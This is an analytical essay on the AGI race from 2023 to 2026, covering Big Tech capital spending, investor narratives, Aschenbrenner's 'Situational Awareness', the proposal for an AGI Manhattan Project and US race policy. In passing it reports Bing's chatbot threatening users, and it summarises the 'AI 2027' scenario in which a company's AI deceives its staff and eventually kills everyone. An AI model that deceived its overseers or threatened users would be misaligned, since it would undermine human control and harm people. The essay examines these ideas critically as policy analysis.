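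Microsoft, the challenger to Google in search, agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI, and on 7 February it added an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said "the race starts today" and told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. A Microsoft finance executive told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. On 8 February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its own chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error.

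Safety suffered at both companies. Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist to leave his wife, so within two weeks Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Bing's share of the world's searches, about 3% according to StatCounter, rose by less than a percentage point over the following year. Google had hurried to meet a threat to search that was much smaller than it seemed. Companies in any industry can make this mistake when they fear a rival's new product.

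The people who did talk about superintelligence in those months mostly urged caution. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Time in January 2023, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." Altman said at an investors' event that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. No major laboratory announced a pause, and in April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to move faster.

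The framing may have added one more competitor. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI, which he later presented as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. ChatGPT's success and his quarrel with Altman would probably have been enough to tempt him to compete anyway.

OpenAI owed a good deal to fear of superintelligence, so the framing helped determine when ChatGPT appeared. But once it had appeared, there is perhaps a 95% chance that Google and Microsoft would have responded in much the same way even if their executives had never heard of an intelligence explosion.

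### Capital spending from 2022 to 2026

Capital spending is the money companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the companies' own reports, and those for 2026 are the forecasts they had given investors by October, as collected in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total ($ billion) |
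|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63.6 | 31.5 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 155.5 |
| 2023 | 52.7 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 28.1 | 154.3 |
| 2024 | 83.0 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 250.3 |
| 2025 | 131.8 | 91.4 | 118.0 | 72.2 | 413.4 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

The companies' spending figures cover slightly different things. Microsoft includes equipment it acquires through long leases, and its figures here are for calendar years rather than its financial years. Amazon's total covers warehouses as well as computing. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $53.3 billion of the $83 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics (2025).

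Total spending did not rise in the first year after ChatGPT. Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic and was cutting back, and spending on AWS also fell for the first time. Meta had spent heavily on the metaverse, a virtual world that attracted few users, and cut its plans after investors objected. Only Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, increased spending sharply, by 45%.

The race to release products therefore began about a year before the race to spend. The delay was partly practical, because data centres take time to plan and Nvidia could not make enough chips in 2023. But the timing also fits a commercial explanation, since evidence that people would pay for AI was new, whereas arguments about superintelligence had been available to these companies for years.

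Spending then rose by 62% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2022 or all of 2023. Amazon spent $78.7 billion of this, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. The forecast for the full year fell slightly between July and October because suppliers delivered capacity to Microsoft late, but the companies still expected to spend more in 2027.

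### How much customers can explain

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so their revenue is the best single sign of ordinary demand. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48%. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said demand still exceeded supply.

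Google's figures allow a rough check on whether such growth could justify the spending. Google Cloud took in $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that quarterly revenue more than doubled in twelve months, Google gained at least $60 billion a year in cloud revenue. Alphabet's capital spending over the same period was about $160 billion.

About 65% of Alphabet's recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years, $160 billion of assets would lose about $20 billion in value each year. If running them costs another $20 billion and investors want a 10% return, or $16 billion, Google would need about $56 billion a year in extra revenue, slightly less than it gained from cloud customers alone.

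The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they had to be replaced after three years, Google would need about $73 billion. But the same equipment also supports Google's search business, which grew by 12%, adding about $27 billion a year. The calculation leaves out the other costs of earning this revenue, and this year's equipment will partly serve next year's customers. Even so, a company with no interest in AGI could have looked at these numbers and decided to build.

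Order backlogs, the contracts that customers have signed but not yet used, also point to strong demand. At the end of 2025 Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion, Amazon $244 billion and Google Cloud $240 billion. But about 45% of Microsoft's backlog came from OpenAI, so at least a quarter of the three companies' total depended on one customer that was losing money and relied on investors.

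Suppliers also invest in their customers, who spend the money on the suppliers' products. Nvidia has bought shares in companies that buy its chips and has backed loans for their data centres. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

Spending has outpaced income at the four companies. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

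If capital spending had grown by 10% a year from its 2022 level, it would have reached about $228 billion in 2026. The forecast is around $730 billion, so by this rough estimate the AI boom accounts for about $500 billion. If a quarter of that extra spending serves AI companies that pay with investors' money, in line with OpenAI's share of the backlogs, ordinary demand would account for about $600 billion, or 83% of the total. If the proportion were half, ordinary demand would still account for about two thirds.

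Stories about AGI explain only part of the remainder, because investors also back companies they expect to sell a lot of software. These stories might account for 5% to 15% of the four companies' spending in 2026, or roughly $35 billion to $110 billion, though this range is a judgement. Even the lower figure exceeds Alphabet's total capital spending in 2022.

### The stories companies tell investors

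The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". In its account, companies' claims that AGI is close make present losses look unimportant and almost any expense look worthwhile. Holding back also seems pointless, because if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. The institute adds that warnings about extinction often have the same effect, because they also present AI as immensely powerful.

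This account fits some investments very well, including two that are hard to explain by current sales. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and in 2024 founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at about $30 billion within a year although it had no product. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has talked about machines far cleverer than people since at least 2017, and in 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI.

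OpenAI wrote AGI into its legal documents. It warned investors to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said that the role of money after AGI might be unpredictable. But its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits. The AI Now Institute's view that this definition follows a plain commercial logic is hard to dispute.

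The largest spenders have mostly emphasized commercial opportunity instead. By Fitzgerald's count, executives at Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence once on their October 2026 calls with investors. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called cloud computing "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Reaching that level from its 2025 revenue of about $129 billion would require growth of roughly 20% to 41% a year.

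Jassy's forecast of a vast future market doesn't require AI to improve itself. He said it might be more convenient if the opportunity were spread over 25 years, but that this was not the world Amazon lived in. Amazon has enough reason to hurry because customers are choosing their suppliers now.

Nadella has openly doubted AGI as a goal. In early 2025 he said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. Microsoft still spent $118 billion that year.

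Mark Zuckerberg is the main exception among the four. In a September 2025 interview, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. Superintelligence might arrive in three years, he argued, and a company that had planned for five would be unprepared. Critics attribute this reasoning to the researchers' framing. A month later, though, he told investors that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power in its existing business.

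Pichai had reached the same conclusion without citing superintelligence. In July 2024 he told investors that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, partly because Google could find other uses for the infrastructure. In 2025 Meta increased its capital spending by 84% and Alphabet by 74%. Forecasts for 2026 imply further rises of about 94% at Meta and 119% at Alphabet. Talk of superintelligence therefore doesn't seem to distinguish the companies whose spending is growing fastest.

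Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and executives choose their words for the audience. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research, has wanted to build AGI since before he founded DeepMind, so that ambition may influence Google's plans even if nobody mentions it to shareholders. But Pichai had to approve the money, and serving cloud customers and defending search were good reasons to do so.

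Such stories also have several sources besides safety researchers. The AI Now Institute traces the term AGI to 1997 and says that companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s and later used it in their marketing. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised broad advances in machine intelligence. Officials hoped for new weapons and feared that Japan would dominate AI. This case weakens the charge against today's researchers because it came long before Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote about powerful AI or foreign rivals.

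Ordinary technology promotion can go even further. In the late 1990s, executives at the telecoms company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Investors paid for far more cable than anyone then needed. Meta's metaverse division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 alone, although nobody had told Zuckerberg that building the first virtual world would bring global dominance.

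The best test of whether a pitch draws on safety researchers' framing is whether it depends on AI improving itself. Anthropic's claim that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch seems to meet this test, because it relied on AI automating much of the economy and later models building on earlier ones. A promise of a large market does not meet it. Neither does a general claim that the winner takes all, since technology investors have said the same about online shops, search engines and taxi apps.

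Until 2025 the four companies could pay for most of their data centres from the profits of advertising, software and shopping, so they had less need to persuade outsiders than start-ups did, which depended on investors' beliefs from the beginning. As the large companies turn to lenders, stories about the future could matter more to them too.

### The share falls of October and November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 investors became much less willing to reward spending. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, the worst day in the company's history. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its earnings missed forecasts and its search revenue grew by 12% when analysts expected 15%. Amazon's shares dropped by about 7% after its results. Microsoft's rose by about 4% because its revenue and profit beat expectations.

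Politics and interest rates then added to the worries. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 4.4% on 5 November, after voters in the midterm elections had backed limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, had already lost about half their value or more since early October.

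Two weeks later the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell by 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public for the first time, and the US government was paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interprets the fall as investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, and thinks the technology could thrive even if many of its backers lose money. But Nvidia's chief executive had also left during a personal scandal, before its board reinstated him, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to concerns about financing. On 4 December shares fell again after reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its target.

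Investors evidently care about revenue, borrowing costs and permission to build. Someone who expected the first company with AGI to dominate all rivals would be unlikely to sell Alphabet because search advertising had grown three percentage points too slowly. The falls are also compatible with a loss of faith in AGI, since OpenAI's shortfall followed a muted response to its latest model. Even in that case, disappointing sales made investors doubt AGI.

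Share prices can change what companies build. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day in October 2022, when it announced plans to spend more. In February 2023 it lowered the planned spending, and the shares rose by more than a fifth.

Signs of a similar effect in 2026 are still small. Nvidia has promised to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers, and Reuters mentions a report that Microsoft is watching some outside data-centre projects more closely. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record, which makes it harder for the company to borrow. The four large companies gave their latest forecasts before the November falls, so their response will show in the figures they publish in early 2027.

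Technology companies cannot stop spending quickly. By the end of September, Google had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies. The European Central Bank counts more than $4 trillion in AI commitments that do not appear on large technology companies' balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Commitments this large can keep companies racing to build for years after the initial enthusiasm has faded.

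Analysts' forecasts do not suggest that investors generally expect an intelligence explosion. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending by the largest cloud companies reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 but only $1.2 trillion in 2030. If AI systems were about to take over AI research, companies would probably want much more computing power each year. The expected plateau looks more like the building of a railway or telephone network, though analysts may just be cautious about distant years.

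### A race without an intelligence explosion

A company can race for AGI without believing that it will set off an intelligence explosion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy announced in June 2026, helps show why. Its model, described earlier, has companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It mainly assumes that companies expect an enormous reward for reaching AGI first and that an unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone.

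Neither assumption involves AI improving itself. The reward could come from customers who stay with their first supplier, or from selling a system that does the work of many employees. It would still follow that more competitors make the race less safe.

In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, richer companies can take more care, so the risk falls. Once there are enough competitors that reaching AGI has negative expected value, extra resources make the race more dangerous. By this reasoning, the nearly fivefold rise in the four companies' capital spending since 2022 has brought AGI closer, but may have made development safer or more dangerous.

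Researchers' framing could still affect spending by changing how big a prize companies expect for winning. In the contest model, a company that values the prize more also spends more. Being first often brings little advantage in technology. Google was far from the first search engine, and Microsoft gained hardly any market share by putting a chatbot into Bing before Google had released Bard. Someone who expects the first company with AGI to win an enormous prize therefore needs a reason why AGI would be different. The best-known reason is rapid self-improvement.

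*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a takeoff, a period of very rapid progress. It divides the pressure to race into three parts: companies prefer profits sooner, they ignore the danger they create for others, and they fear losing the prize to a rival. All three could exist in a slowly improving industry, so the takeoff assumption seems to affect how strong the pressure is more than whether it exists.

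The Harris School model also helps explain why company heads warn about AI while spending billions on it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of its authors, says in the University of Chicago announcement that companies may sincerely want common rules, because these would let them take more care without falling behind. If one company could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals would slow down too, and all of them might be better off.

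A company's promise to slow down is hard to believe if it could return to full speed whenever it liked. Lenders could make the promise more believable by refusing to fund further expansion. But if few competitors were left, the shortage of money might also lead each of them to spend less on safety.

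## "Situational Awareness" and the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The heads of Amazon, Microsoft and Google mostly justified their spending without mentioning an intelligence explosion. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one central to his 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI would soon improve itself, that the first country to have such AI would dominate the rest, and that the United States had to get there first. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress called for a government programme to build AGI.

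Aschenbrenner came from the wider safety community. He worked for the charity of the cryptocurrency company FTX and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. But Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that same month that he had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

### The argument step by step

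The first step is automated research. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner says that AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, all on a computer. He thought AI could match the best of them by the end of 2027. A leading company employs a few hundred such researchers, but he estimated that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of about 100 million of them.

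The second step is the explosion, in which Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could probably make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. He estimated that better algorithms let the same computing power do about 3.2 times as much each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years.

This means a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. He chose the lower figure mainly because researchers need computing power for experiments, and automating the researchers would not supply more chips. He also accepted that the last part of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could delay the explosion by a couple of years. The best counterargument he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic AI researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. If academics are held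 back by too little computing power, automated researchers could be too.

The third step, decisive strategic advantage, depends heavily on the second. A two-month lead gives a company algorithms about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's at the normal pace of progress, but almost seven times as efficient at ten times that pace. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as American technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could even destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could fire them.

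Aschenbrenner concluded that democracies must win the AGI race. He expected China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it could pull ahead within months. He argued that Cold War arms control was more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and had little to gain by cheating.

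Aschenbrenner recognized the danger of losing control of AI and saw it as a reason to get further ahead. He thought developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that only a country with a long lead would have time to. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from similar beliefs about dominance but argues against racing.

Automated research has begun, on a smaller scale than the essay describes. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a summary of Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors, reports that OpenAI's research group now gets about eight working days from AI agents for each human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate by October 2026, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Aschenbrenner puts the overall acceleration at 1.5 to 2 times,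 well short of tenfold.

### The essay's readers

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He said this claim was descriptive and compared the change of mood he expected in Washington to the sudden response to Covid in March 2020. But he also called such a project the only sane option. The Observer's *How's this for a bombshell* criticised the essay for turning from a warning to humanity into a rallying cry for the defence industry.

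People close to power noticed the essay. Ivanka Trump, the daughter of the future president, recommended it on social media in September 2024. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, tells the military to help the "Free World" win the AGI race, though similar language is common in American writing about China.

It is much harder to find a decision by the Biden administration that the essay changed. Biden's main order on AI and national security came out in October 2024, but he had commissioned it a year earlier. Some of his officials had also been discussing AGI since at least 2022.

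Similar ideas also reached Washington from other sources. Transformer describes an "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei set out in October 2024, in which democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. Amodei credited it to a RAND draft. Even without Aschenbrenner, officials could have got much the same advice from Amodei, the head of a leading AI company.

Altman had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in his 2015 emails to Musk. In 2017, according to Transformer, he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

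*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the government could set up and protect such a project. It says people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. Its authors had spent twelve months on the study by spring 2025, so they started at about the time the essay appeared and may well have had the idea already.

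### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the bipartisan US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The Commission has a reputation for hawkish proposals. On 19 November 2024 it published its annual report, with 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

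The Commission wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of others. But Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the Commission proposed no specific investment strategies. The recommendation also set no conditions on safety, although it defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

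The Commission had little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's finding that the US and China were "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology. This is a reason to worry about Chinese competition in general, but not evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

The proposal's most prominent advocate was Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. He told Martina and Tong that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. This argument doesn't require AI to improve itself and could apply to earlier technologies such as steam engines.

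Helberg had also held such views for years. His 2021 book, *The Wires of War*, describes a struggle between the United States and its authoritarian rivals for control of the internet's technology. His employer stood to gain from more military spending on AI. He would therefore probably have wanted a large government programme even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.

The Commission credited neither Aschenbrenner nor any safety researcher in the recommendation. He could plausibly have influenced it, since people working on AI policy could hardly have missed his essay. The timing and the shared Manhattan Project comparison also fit that explanation. But the comparison was already in use, and the new emphasis on AGI could have come from OpenAI or Anthropic. There is perhaps a 25% chance that the Commission would not have put AGI at the top of its list without the essay. Even without it, a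 less specific call for more spending on AI was almost certain, because commissioners were already worried about Chinese technology.

Congress did not create an AGI Manhattan Project. In December 2025 it took the much smaller step of ordering the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. A month earlier, President Trump had launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

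Private spending had made a government crash programme less necessary for rapid progress. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent eight times that adjusted figure on capital projects in 2024 alone.

### Two warnings from the same premise

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional American company that automates its own research. China steals one of its models and stays close behind. By autumn 2027 the company's AI is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and staff find signs that it has been deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to continue.

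The story has two endings. If the committee continues because it fears China, the AI eventually kills everyone. If it slows down and replaces the deceptive AI with one that people can understand, most things turn out very well. The company can slow down partly because the government gives it its American rivals' computing power. Even in the hopeful ending, safety depends on having a lead that leaves time to slow down, as it does in Aschenbrenner's essay.

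Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government. He told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up under the power of Chinese AI.

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes a passage from *AI 2027* in which defence officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. He says defence intellectuals already share many of these fears. The story may therefore have confirmed its readers' worries more often than it created them.

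The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse published Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025. They think a century of technological progress could happen within a decade, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view, but they focus on how societies would cope. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, possible coups and questions about the rights of digital minds much faster than their institutions normally make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that aligned superintelligence (one that does what people intend) could solve some of these problems, but they think others will arrive before it does.

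They therefore recommend preparing now, and they discuss agreements to share power after AGI arrives. Such agreements would reduce the incentive to race, because a country that expected a share of the benefits would lose less by coming second.

"Situational Awareness" has had its most visible influence among academics. Rendall and colleagues use it to show how fast AI might develop, and then argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race.

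### Whether readers dropped the warning

The Commission's recommendation comes closest to the pattern that critics describe, in which readers accept the researchers' premise but disregard their warning. It calls for AGI as soon as possible and does not mention controlling it. However, Helberg's public argument relied on rivalry between states, so he may never have accepted the researchers' premise.

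Other readers, by contrast, remembered the warning, but thought it mattered less than the danger of coming second or that winning was the way to deal with it. Vance took the danger seriously enough to discuss a pause, but thought rivalry might make one impossible. The article from Marine Corps University argues that the military should both win the race and avert existential risks that would remain for the winner. Aschenbrenner had worked professionally on the problem of control and wrote pages about it.

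If so, repeating the warning more forcefully would do little to slow the race. An official who thinks a lead improves safety could hear that AI is dangerous and conclude that the lead should be longer. To change that official's mind, researchers would have to challenge the belief that a lead improves safety, for instance by showing that China would accept a verifiable limit or that an American lead would not last.

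A longer lead also improves safety less if it comes with greater enmity, as in the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake and described China's government as a regime that worshipped a mass murderer. A Chinese official who believed that Washington shared this view would have more reason to fear an American lead. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expected countries to be strongly tempted to attack each other's AI data centres before a rival could gain a permanent lead.

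### Superintelligence and how wars are won

Several critics accept that AI could become very powerful but object to treating it as a guarantee of military dominance. Kannegieter (2024) argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that "Situational Awareness" rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

One objection is that most wars are limited. A country fights for a particular aim and stops when that aim is no longer worth the fighting. In Afghanistan the United States had an enormous technological advantage and spent about $2.3 trillion, but it left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Better weapons would have killed more of the Taliban without making Afghans support the government in Kabul or making Americans willing to stay.

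The Gulf War is also a more complicated example than Aschenbrenner suggests. In a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, the military scholar Stephen Biddle argued that American technology had such a large effect because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. In his view, the same weapons would have achieved less against a more skilful army. The coalition also left Saddam Hussein in power, and he stayed there for another twelve years.

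Lindsay argues that war depends on judgement about goals and values, which machines cannot supply. Sensors can collect more information and drones can strike faster, but people must still decide what the war is for and when to end it. He thinks over-confidence in AI is more likely to lead countries into long, bloody wars than to bring them quick victories. He also thought the chance of AGI by 2041 was about zero. That prediction looks much weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research, but his point about political goals doesn't depend on it.

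Defenders of Aschenbrenner's view can answer that these examples involve modest advantages. If superintelligence made victory very easy, a country could achieve even limited aims without straining its budget or its voters' patience. A government could also dominate its rivals without occupying them, by disabling their nuclear weapons and then dictating terms. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the United States never expected to get its way by threats alone.

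This answers the comparison with Afghanistan well, but it makes the argument depend on whether superintelligence could reliably disarm a nuclear power, since an attacker that missed a few submarines could lose several cities. Rendall and colleagues add that espionage might make any lead short-lived, and that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis even if such a strike were impossible.

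Other critics object to the word "inevitable". Aschenbrenner thought officials would have to treat superintelligence as a weapon once they understood it, but governments have some choice about what counts as a threat to survival. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has traced how a taboo grew up around nuclear weapons. American leaders seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953 but hardly considered it against Iraq in 1991, although the weapons had become far better. By the same reasoning, a government could tightly control AI that helps people make biological weapons without turning all AI development into a military project. Essays that call securitization of the whole field inevitable make it easier for governments to choose it.

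### The essay as an investment thesis

Aschenbrenner has had a more visible effect on financial markets than on government. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, began investing soon after the essay came out. Its best-known strategy, the "Leopold trade", is to buy shares in companies that supply data centres and bet against software companies that AI might replace.

The fund grew quickly and then nearly collapsed. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) reports that it had gained 439% in 2026 before shares in chip companies fell in July. It had borrowed heavily and had to sell most of its public shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports a 65% loss for the third quarter. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year.

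Estimates of the fund's size vary. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, says its assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, drawing on the Financial Times, says it managed more than $20 billion before the crisis. The $45 billion figure probably includes borrowed money. In mid-November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion.

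Some of the fund's money helped companies race, since a private company can spend what investors pay for its new shares. But in most of its public trades, the fund bought shares from other investors, which helps a company only indirectly by raising its share price. The fund's entire $45 billion at its peak was about 6% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The fund's influence extended beyond its own investments because other people studied its filings for ideas, but these four companies had started to increase their spending before the essay appeared.

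The Leopold trade also depended on only part of the essay's argument. It made money if companies bought more chips and electricity, whether or not AI set off an intelligence explosion or gave America power over China. Aschenbrenner still expects an intelligence explosion. According to 晓静's summary of his letter of 24 November 2026, he predicted about three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He also expected the leading AI companies' combined annual revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

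Aschenbrenner's forecasts have so far been better on business than on politics. Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, quoted by Prajan, credits him with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget and that AI would hurt traditional software companies. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about governments. Washington loosened its export controls when he expected it to tighten security, and it has not taken over the leading laboratories.

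If the essay had strongly influenced policy, more of its political forecasts would probably have come true, since officials could have acted on them directly. The chance that American policy up to the end of 2026 would have been substantially different without it is perhaps 10%. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project could still come true, since its deadline does not pass until 2028. But officials who start one by then will have seen AI systems do much of what he described, so they will hardly need his essay to persuade them.

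## US race policy under officials who doubt that AGI is near

Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to take ideas like his more and more seriously. But the AI advisers whom President Trump brought into the White House in 2025 rejected the most important one, that AGI was about to give someone lasting dominance. Their time making American AI policy is the closest real example of a race without that belief. They still described AI as a race with China, though they meant something different by winning it.

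### What the advisers believed

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI "czar" in January 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Both stated their views most clearly in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people. Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

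Sacks specifically disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the best models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another. Sacks therefore knew the researchers' argument and rejected it.

Many people in the industry had similar doubts. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Sam Altman, who had been eager in January to say that AGI was near, now thought the term wasn't useful. A commentator quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* replied to Krishnan that he was reading too much into a name, because OpenAI had given the GPT-5 label to a cheap, fast model while holding back a stronger one. The reply has held up better than Krishnan's verdict, since AI agents now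 do a growing share of the leading companies' research. But the advisers based policy on what they believed at the time.

### The AI Action Plan

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety information. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its own strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes its opening claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Officials said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, but did not mention AGI.

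Most of the plan would suit a government promoting any valuable industry. Officials proposed removing regulations, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. The administration also set out to export what it called the American AI technology stack, which Phenomenal World (2025) describes as chips, data storage and AI models sold around the world. Transformer reports that Sacks said winning the AI race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

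Success by this definition is a market share, which can rise one year and fall the next, so the race has no finish line. Yet the plan keeps the urgency of a race that has one by comparing the contest to the space race, which the United States won by landing on the Moon.

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), published four days after the plan, called the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". It argued that an American lead meant little because innovations spread quickly. AI Frontiers warned against reading a clear strategy into the plan because factions in Washington were still fighting over one decision after another.

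The plan also contained some ideas that safety researchers had promoted for years. Officials recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of advanced models for national security risks, proposals that would be unusual in a strategy for an industry like steel or shipbuilding.
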